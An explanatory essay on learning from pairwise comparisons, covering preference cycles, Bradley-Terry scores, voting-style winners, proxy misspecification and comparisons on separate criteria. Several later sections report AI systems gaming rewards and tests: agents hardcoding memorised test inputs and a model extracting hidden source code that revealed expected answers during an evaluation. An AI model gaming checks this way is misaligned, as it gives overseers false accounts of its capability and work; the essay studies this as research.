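# Learning value-aligned models from pairwise comparisons on several criteria

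## Pairwise comparisons and what it means to win them

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. In a typical problem, a developer has to choose among several candidate models for one task, such as several programs that can drive the same car. Nobody can write down a formula for good driving, but people who watch two of the programs drive can tell which did better, and often in what respect, such as safety or speed. UChicago CS's *Learning When Objectives Are Hard to Specify* (2022), the announcement of a talk by Kush Bhatia, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes this problem and proposes selecting the model from comparisons that people make separately on each such respect, or criterion. The model that wins on safety may lose on speed, and even with a single criterion, it takes some care to define which model has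 won.

### The preference matrix

A pairwise comparison is an answer to the question which of two models, or two outputs, is better. A single answer is noisy: people disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently tomorrow. So researchers collect many answers for each pair and record the shares in a preference matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of comparisons that model i wins against model j. Whatever one model wins the other loses, so the two entries for a pair add up to 100%, and a model's entry against itself is 50% by convention. Here is a matrix for three models:

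| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| **B** | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| **C** | 80% | 30% | 50% |

If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 80%, the preferences form a cycle and are intransitive.

Circles are sometimes the result of mistakes, but a group can also produce one when every member is consistent. If three equal groups rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the similar point that a single language model's answers to repeated questions can form a circle because they come from several orderings, each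 consistent.

Pooling can't fully explain the matrix above, though. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". If everyone had a consistent ranking, the three shares would add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 210%, so at least one person in ten must agree with all three statements, which makes that person's own preferences cyclic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, someone may sensibly choose between A and B on speed, between B and C on comfort, and between C and A on safety.

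### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual way to use comparisons is to boil them down to one number per option. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each option has a score r and that the scores alone fix how often one option beats another:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and an item whose score is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

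Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually relies on this formula. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which learns from these comparisons to give an output a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Comparisons are attractive because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to rank many or write a good one, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*.

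The annotator can also be a language-model judge, a language model that compares or grades outputs in a person's place. *ELSPR* (2025) gives VicunaEval, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as examples of evaluation systems built on such judges. Their preferences can be cyclic too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which studies preferences between long answers to questions, reports that transitivity was violated at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of this is plain error, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces part of it to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. With GPT-3.5-Turbo (now a very old model) as the judge, the bias showed up on over 96% of the instructions. The same paper also found cycles among answers of similar quality, which are harder to dismiss as error.

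### What the scores recover when the assumption fails

Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a cycle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In the example, A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 2.33 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A beats C at 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time, but A actually beats C 20% of the time.

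People fit the formula anyway. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fit gives B and C the same score and puts A about 0.41 below them. It predicts that B beats A 60% of the time, but B actually wins only 40%, so the fit favors the wrong one. It also predicts that C beats A 60% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, and that B and C are evenly matched, when B wins 70%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, the fit finds the preference matrix closest to the true one among all those that Bradley-Terry scores can produce. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. This weighting can change the fitted order. If A and B are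 compared ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the order becomes C, A, B, and A moves from last place to above B even though nobody's preferences have changed.

(The formula isn't always wrong. Pukdee and colleagues also show that it is sure to hold if, for a given prompt, the winning and the losing answer are independent draws, as when a developer makes good answers with one generator and bad ones with another. It can hold for other data too.)

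If every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a version of the short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, no small change to any one score improves the fit, so each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate. A higher score always gives a higher predicted average, so ranking the options by score or by observed average win rate gives the same order. In the example, A averages 43.3% (counting the 50% against itself) and B and C average 53.3% each, so the fit ties B with C.

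Siththaranjan and colleagues were worried about the averaging itself, because it hides the effect of anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the data. They call such factors hidden context, and the criterion used for a comparison can be one of them. For instance, annotators compared answers for helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's public preference data and for harmlessness in another. A reward model trained on both parts at once trades one criterion off against the other at a rate that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the data happen to contain.

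The ranking can be worse once the reward model has to generalise. The results on average win rates assume that each answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. They constructed populations in which every annotator prefers one answer to another but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the two the other way round. This proves that such populations exist but doesn't indicate how common they are.

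Bradley-Terry scores mispredict votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million of these votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. The factor is 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models from one laboratory. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ. If they are right, the formula is least accurate for the comparison a laboratory probably cares about most, between its new version and its old one.

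### Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winners

Scores aside, one can read a winner straight off the preference matrix, and there is more than one way to do it.

A Condorcet winner is a model that wins more than half of its comparisons against each of the others. When one exists, it is hard to dispute that it should count as the best. The example has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) checked how often search engines' ranking programs lack a Condorcet winner. They drew sets of programs from a pool of 136, and the chance of finding a winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. The comparisons were decided by simulated clicks, so this is only indirect evidence about people. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) did find a Condorcet winner in the one chatbot dataset it examines.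 GPT-4 beat every other selected model in human votes from Chatbot Arena, even though the rest of the results violated stricter versions of transitivity. One clear leader is enough for a Condorcet winner, however inconsistent the results among the other models, so one should expect the winner to be missing mainly when the top models are closely matched.

A Borda winner is a model with the highest average win rate, meaning the best chance of beating an opponent picked at random from the list. One always exists, though there may be ties. A Bradley-Terry fit also ranks it first when all pairs appear equally often, so standard RLHF implicitly pushes towards Borda winners.

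The Condorcet winner, the model that beats every rival more than half the time, can have a much lower average win rate than another model. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) describes a case in which one model beats every rival 51% of the time, while a second beats the first only 49% of the time but always beats the others. With ten models, the first has an average win rate of 50.9% and the second 89.9%, counting each model's comparison with itself as 50%. Many people would prefer the second model.

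A weakness of the Borda winner is that it depends on what else is on the list, so whoever draws up the list can decide who wins. In the example, B and C tie at 53.3%. Adding an exact copy of A raises C's average to 60% and lowers B's to 50%, because C easily beats both A and its copy, while B loses to both. Adding a copy of B instead puts B ahead of C by 52.5% to 47.5%.

Near-copies are common with language models. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that developers can easily crowd a leaderboard with closely related versions of a model. In RLHF, the options are answers sampled from a language model, and the same answer appears in many wordings. Procaccia and colleagues proved that near-copies can shift the rewards that the standard fit learns, and observed this in a small experiment with a single prompt and language models as annotators.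 Their fix gives an answer less weight the more close neighbours it has. It worked in that experiment, but it requires first defining "close".

The von Neumann winner avoids both difficulties by allowing a mixture of models to win, as well as a single model. A policy is a rule, here usually a trained model, that decides what a system does in each situation. A mixture is a policy that picks one of several models at random with fixed probabilities. A von Neumann winner is a mixture that wins at least half of its comparisons against each model. Dudík and colleagues introduced the name, but the idea is older and is known in social choice theory as a maximal lottery.

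In the example the von Neumann winner uses A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. A car could do this by rolling a die before each ride: A drives on a one or a two, B on a three, four or five, and C on a six. The mixture's win rates are:

- against A: 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 40% + 1/6 × 80% = 50%
- against B: 1/3 × 60% + 1/2 × 50% + 1/6 × 30% = 50%
- against C: 1/3 × 20% + 1/2 × 70% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%

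The weighted mix of A, B and C ties with each of the three models. When three models beat each other in a circle, each model's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. C beats A by 30 points more than an even split, B beats C by 20, and A beats B by 10, so the weights of B, A and C are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. B gets the most weight because the most lopsided contest is between A and C.

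An exact copy of A would share A's third of the probability, leaving B's and C's unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the mixture even when it is arbitrarily close to the original. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner and gets all the probability, so anyone who preferred the 89.9% model to the 50.9% one has the same objection to the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues give a five-model matrix in which the model with the best average win rate, 54%, gets no probability, and the von Neumann winner is an even split between three others.

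In practice, a mixture seems to use only a few options rather than spreading over every model on the list, including the bad ones. Among more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from search data, no von Neumann winner used more than five options, and the great majority used one or three. Using a mixture also doesn't require running several models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes an experiment with circular preferences among three colours, in which a single language model trained towards the maximal lottery returned each colour about a third of the time.

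### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The reason comes from game theory. Two players, A and B, each choose a model or a mixture of models, and A's payoff is the win rate of A's choice against B's. What one player gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that once mixtures are allowed, announcing one's choice first is no handicap, even though the opponent can then look for the best reply. The highest win rate A can guarantee when A announces first equals the lowest win rate B can hold A to when B announces first.

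Write P(p, q) for the win rate of mixture p against mixture q. Then, in one line,

max over p of min over q of P(p, q) = min over q of max over p of P(p, q) = 1/2.

The left-hand equality is the theorem, and the value of 1/2 follows from symmetry. Let v be the left side. Because P(p, q) = 1 − P(q, p), swapping the players shows that the middle expression equals 1 − v. The two are equal by the theorem, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. Some mixture p therefore attains at least 1/2 against every opponent, as the definition requires. No mixture can guarantee more, since the opponent can always copy it and tie.

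A mixture with this guarantee therefore always exists, but a small change in who answers can change its weights a lot. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree on the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80% to 20%, so their preferences form a cycle. If English speakers make up 51% of the users, model 1 is a Condorcet winner and gets all the weight. If they make up 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each and model 2 gets the remaining 1%.

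Despite this, the guarantee barely changes. The mixture computed for the 49% population still wins 49.4% of its comparisons against its worst opponent in the 51% population. That is good enough for anyone who wants a policy that wins about half its comparisons on average, but the weights are not reliable as a ranking.

Win rates also leave out how strongly people feel. If 51% slightly prefer A and 49% can't stand it, A wins. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical win rates and yet differ in average satisfaction, so no rule based on these win rates can always find the most satisfying option. They also report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues that favours the von Neumann winner. It assumes that each annotator answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter η that is high when people rarely pick the answer they like less. For large η, every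 rule that gets one comparison from each annotator has some population for which the best achievable average satisfaction is at least about η/2 times what the rule delivers. The von Neumann winner attains that bound, while the top option of a Bradley-Terry fit can fall short by a factor of about η or more.

### The linearity assumption

The checks above and the minimax argument both depend on the linearity assumption, which is that a mixture's win rate equals the weighted average of its members' win rates.

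A mixture of two models can never beat both of them. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and a mixture uses A with probability w and B otherwise. Against A, the mixture wins 50% of the time when it uses A and 40% when it uses B. Its win rate is 40% + w × 10%, which stays below 50% unless w is 1 and the mixture is just A. In general, the mixture can beat A only if B beats A, and can beat B only if A beats B, and those can't both be true.

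Whether linearity is a reasonable assumption depends on what people see. If each comparison shows a single ride by a model drawn at random from the mixture, linearity follows from arithmetic. If people instead judge the mixture as a whole, after seeing how it behaves over many rides, they may well prefer it to either of its components. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give an example with a comfortable driving policy and a fast one, where a majority prefers the half-and-half mixture to either policy. The overall answers alone don't show why. The paper therefore assumes linearity for each criterion but not for the overall comparison, and replaces the von Neumann winner with a Blackwell winner, a mixture chosen for its win rates on all the criteria together.

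## Why good performance is hard to specify

Comparisons are noisy and can run in circles, so why would anyone choose a driving policy this way instead of writing down what good driving is? The usual argument has four steps:

1. A written objective leaves out some of what people care about.
2. A system that optimises the objective strongly will exploit the omissions.
3. People recognise good performance more easily than they can describe it.
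4. So developers should learn objectives from people's judgements.

According to UChicago CS's announcement, Bhatia's 2022 talk covered two parts of this argument, the comparison framework and what happens when a system over-optimises a badly specified objective. Critics have disputed every step of the argument. It mostly holds, but its conclusion should be weaker because systems can exploit learned objectives too.

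### What a written objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the worry about omissions mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot, representing any AI system, receives a proxy for the person's preferences that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used them up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world in small steps and eventually raises the proxy as high as the resources allow.

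Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Attention is finite, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Only revenue is easy to measure, while engagement and diversity are costly to measure and well-being is the hardest of all. The designers settle on revenue and engagement, and the proxy here is the sum of those two. Suppose both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. One path for the robot looks like this:

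| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises true utility at first, because the platform began with too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, further optimization lowers true utility. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the proxy rises by about 0.1 and true utility falls by almost 2.

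Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute and raise the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

The damage depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Here they cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss, and a platform that started with 10 for diversity and zero for everything else would even gain, with its true utility rising from 10 to 14.1. The paper's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Precisely, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded.) Under this assumption, fully optimising any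 fixed, incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility to any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts from the feasible state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u. Shifting a little more from an omitted attribute to a listed one raises the proxy further. The new state must have utility below u, because the old one had the highest proxy value of all the states at or above u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy therefore ends up below u.

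However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete proxy can be safe if the person keeps revising it so that it always includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, the proxy would include revenue and engagement until all four attributes are at 5. The person would then switch the robot off, because the total of 20 is the highest possible. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell describes such proxies as giving local directions of improvement without defining what one wants in the long run. Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

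Both remedies are hard to apply. The robot can leave the omitted attributes alone only if it knows what they are, and nobody could list them in the first place. Revising the objective works only if the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react and the person can tell what matters most in each new situation, so even the best defence of written objectives relies on people judging what they see.

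Writing a longer objective helps only to a limited extent because criteria depend on each other. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) points out that the right amount of detail in an answer depends on the reader's expertise, which also affects what counts as helpful or concise. It concludes that no finite set of rules or examples can fully specify such preferences, and recommends teaching systems what to avoid. The objection to finite sets also applies to pairwise comparisons, since any set of them is a finite set of examples.

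### What a strong optimiser does with the omissions

The robot in the model optimizes the proxy fully. Real systems stop earlier, possibly before the optimization becomes harmful. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the usual definition of hackability, from Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. The second and fourth rows of the table are such a pair, since the proxy is higher for the fourth and the true utility is higher for the second. This condition is weak, and it doesn't determine which policy a trained system ends up with.

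Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) tested this with small neural networks in four simulations: traffic control, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each task, built nine flawed proxies, trained networks on the proxies and measured both rewards.

In one traffic simulation, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway, and a neural network controls some of them. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars so that they never merged. The far more numerous highway cars then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp stood still and the average commute got much longer.

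The switch was abrupt. At a certain network size the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They saw one with four of the nine proxies, and a fifth proxy lowered the true reward without a sudden jump. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would have missed the drop. The proxies had three kinds of error:

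| Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | Larger networks lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right criteria, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | Different criteria for the same goal, such as speed for commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Right quantity, but measured in only some places or times | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did harm less often than wrong criteria, though this pattern is tentative because there were only nine cases. Longer training can also do harm where a larger network doesn't. In Riverraid, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little seemed harmless as networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

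The count of five failures also depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, so they count as failures, although a well-insured patient would probably prefer them.

Flawed proxies are often harmless, and some theory, building on Goodhart's law, describes when. The law says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If a proxy is the true goal plus an error, the options that score highest on it are those where either the goal or the error is extreme. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. If they are more common in the error, high scores mostly reflect error, and further optimisation becomes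 useless or even harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the correlation between proxy and goal is only a first check, because the goal can keep rising after the two stop being correlated.

This is a fair objection to the claim that strong optimisers always do harm, but it's hard to use in practice because extreme cases are rare in ordinary data. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and found that it was positive in most of their cases, including some where the true reward later fell.

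### What newer experiments confirm and correct

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that systems exploit flawed rewards, but it contradicts the expectation that larger models always do so more. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The share of outputs that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. But even the largest model's answers were worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons, compared with 26.4% when the reward also checked the answer. A still larger model did the judging, so these figures are estimates of how people would judge.

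Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a similar pattern in programming. They asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a simple parser to an operating system kernel, and let them see one set of tests. Every model passed nearly all of these. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the written specification required. Every model did worse on these tests, and the weaker models did much worse than the stronger ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler. But an agent that honestly tries to make its features work together and fails shows the same gap, so some of what the benchmark counts as reward hacking may be incompetence.

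Training methods also seem to matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with more reinforcement learning, and warns against inferring an effect of model size from comparisons between different models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also describes a phase transition, but one related to task length. Exploits suddenly became much more common once a task had five linked steps.

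*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed effect of capability. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, models went back to cheating sooner. Models turn to cheating when honest work earns too little reward. Stronger models can earn more of the reward honestly, so they would cheat less on tasks they can do and start again on tasks they can't. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since its models began to cheat when their true reward levelled off or dropped.

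Many of these experiments make cheating unusually easy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that models can game their objectives but considers it uncertain whether they would under natural conditions. One relevant case comes from an evaluation that wasn't designed to study cheating at all. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one scores such attempts:

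| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same set of attempts, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. It also believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so writing them more carefully might have helped. But METR still had to decide what counted as cheating before it could say how capable the model was.

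### Preferences as a stand-in for values

People may find it much easier to pick the better of two performances than to define a good one. But their choice expresses a preference, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values.

The paper calls preference a thin concept because it ranks two options without including the reason. Someone who prefers one ride to another may have liked the early braking or the quiet engine, and without knowing which, a developer can't predict what that person will want on an icy road. In some choices, neither option is better. The paper gives the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If a form requires an answer, the person will still pick one,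 and a reward model will turn that choice into a number.

Preferences also change, partly by adapting to what is available. This matters more when the AI system itself changes them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying preferences is the only standard, a system that respects people's choices looks the same as one that shapes what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current methods still treat preferences as static and the same for everyone. If most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their majority view won't avoid it.

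Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make much of this defence themselves. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. They also point out that annotators in RLHF usually answer questions such as how well a response follows its instructions, rather than reporting their personal wishes, so their answers are evidence about the standard that training aims at. Choosing a driving policy fits this description well, but a general assistant that helps someone for years does not.

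The critique even gives a reason to ask about criteria separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision as a three-stage process in which a person evaluates the options by several concepts, weighs the results against each other, and then decides. An overall comparison records only the final decision. A comparison on one criterion gets closer to the first stage and, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), can be far more objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard separate reward models for separate values, weighted by context, as an intermediate solution that may be adequate for systems with a limited scope.

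For general systems, one alternative to preference matching is to have the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. *Position* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but objects that people with harmful values may negotiate standards that endorse them. It proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard. Under either approach, someone has to decide what annotators should judge before collecting comparisons.

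### Learned objectives are proxies too

The harder objection is that an objective learned from judgements is also a proxy. Pan and colleagues mention two early examples of such proxies failing. In the video game Pong, an agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. In text summarisation, a model that over-optimised a learned reward wrote summaries that people judged worse.

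Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a theoretical version of this problem, in which a highly capable agent maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants, while random behaviour is safe. Fitting the objective to people's choices doesn't remove this requirement, because the objective can't contain more information than the data on those choices. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill would be disastrous, so it doesn't describe a present-day driving policy. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

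The risk of exploiting a loophole therefore depends on how hard one optimises against the judgements. Choosing among five finished driving policies can't uncover a loophole that none of them already uses, but training a new policy against a reward model can, and the risk grows with longer training. Judgements have a practical advantage over a formula because people can compare new behaviour as soon as it appears, so developers can carry out the repeated revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

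Some researchers would rely less on observed preferences and more on principles fixed in advance. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives consistency as an example. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the system infers without asking that they prefer A to C. The resulting ranking has no cycles, even when the person's actual preferences are cyclic. In that case, any of the three options can rank first, depending on which two pairs the system asks about first.

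Asking about each criterion separately can show where a cycle comes from, but the developer must again write part of the specification, the list of criteria. If the list contains safety and speed but not comfort, the chosen policy may brake hard at every corner even if every answer is accurate. A list is easier to write than a formula because the developer doesn't have to measure or weigh the criteria. But a developer who optimizes heavily for an incomplete list faces the same problem as the platform that left out well-being.

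## What a criterion is, and whether people judge one more reliably than the whole

To collect comparisons on safety or comfort, a developer has to turn each word into a question that people can answer about two rides. In the framework of Bhatia and colleagues, a criterion is one respect in which people compare two models, and each criterion has its own preference matrix. The entry p(A, B; j) is the probability that A beats B on criterion j. The stacked matrices form the preference tensor. Five models make ten pairs, so with five criteria there are 50 win rates to estimate.

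The criteria people use to judge a system are easy to confuse with its objectives, which are what a designer sets it to achieve, but the two don't have to match. In the driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, each of the five candidate policies came from its own reward function, while viewers answered separate questions, such as which car was more predictable.

A measurable feature, such as a trip's duration, is different again because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas someone has to judge whether a ride is comfortable. The older field of decision analysis combines measurement and judgment. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) treat a criterion as a measurable scale on which each person has a value function, a formula for how much that person values each point. In their example,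 raising a car's range from 100 to 200 km is worth 10 units to a commuter but only 2 to someone who drives long distances, for whom 200 km is still poor.

The commuter and the long-distance driver have different viewpoints, and each judges every criterion from their own. Confusing criteria with viewpoints is probably the most harmful of these mistakes, because disagreement between people can produce the same data as conflict between criteria.

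### One torn passenger or two camps

Suppose A is a comfortable car and B a fast one, and A wins 60% of the overall comparisons. Here are three populations that would produce this result:

| Passengers | A wins overall | A wins on comfort | A wins on speed | Same person gives two different overall answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides by comfort 60% of the time and by speed 40% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 48% |
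| 60% always decide by comfort, 40% always by speed | 60% | 100% | 0% | never |
| Everyone decides by comfort, but they disagree about which car is more comfortable | 60% | 60% | 0% | never |

By asking about comfort and speed separately, a developer can identify the population that disagrees about comfort. The developer can't distinguish a population of torn passengers from one split into two camps this way, because passengers in both populations agree that A is more comfortable and B is faster. To distinguish those two, the developer has to ask the same person the overall question more than once.

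This difference affects what the developer should build. If each passenger is torn between comfort and speed, they may welcome one car that compromises between the two. If one camp wants comfort and the other wants speed, passengers would be better off with a choice of cars, since a compromise gives neither camp what it wants. If people disagree about comfort itself, the developer should first find out what they mean by it. Some may be thinking of noise and others of braking, in which case "comfort" should be split into two criteria.

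One way to preserve disagreement is to learn several reward functions instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a weight and require pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the two cars, a comfort function with weight 60% and a speed function with weight 40% match the annotators' 60–40 split exactly. A single function has to rank one car first. If it ranks A first, it predicts that 100% of annotators prefer A, and its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

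Halpern and colleagues prove that, to bring the average squared error down to ε, the number of functions needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known shares, so they add functions one at a time, training each on the error that remains. In their experiments, the resulting sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single function. A developer can then train one policy per function and either show users answers from all the policies, let each user choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. Picking at random would serve the two camps badly, because comfort lovers would get the fast car 40% of the time.

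Calibration doesn't reveal who the annotators are. The same two weighted functions fit the torn passengers just as well as the two camps. Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator has fixed, consistent preferences, so their model attributes every split to differences between people. (For the same reason, no such set can exactly match the earlier matrix in which A, B and C beat each other in a circle.)

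Even if everyone is consistent, infinitely many populations can fit the same pooled shares. For example, every pair splits 50–50 if half the people rank three models A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, but also if half rank them B-A-C and the other half C-A-B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, so the pooled data don't show which model would be the natural compromise.

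Richer questions can sometimes tell apart people who answer anonymously. Auriau and colleagues consider two people who both answer every question, with no record of who gave which answer. The questions ask for an amount rather than which car is better. For example, if a car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, what price would make a 400 km car equally attractive? The two answers are €34,000 and €43,000. Each further question adds another unlabelled pair, so after ten questions there are 512 ways to divide the answers between the two people.

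The solution is to ask questions that link earlier ones. As a simplified example, suppose two buyers value every euro equally. One would pay €1,000 and the other €3,000 for the first extra 100 km. For the next 100 km, one would pay €2,000 and the other €5,000. If the same buyer gave the lower answer both times, the answers for the full 200 km will be €3,000 and €8,000. If not, they will be €6,000 and €5,000. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions always identifies both value functions when the answers are exact and the functions are made of straight segments that change slope at known points.

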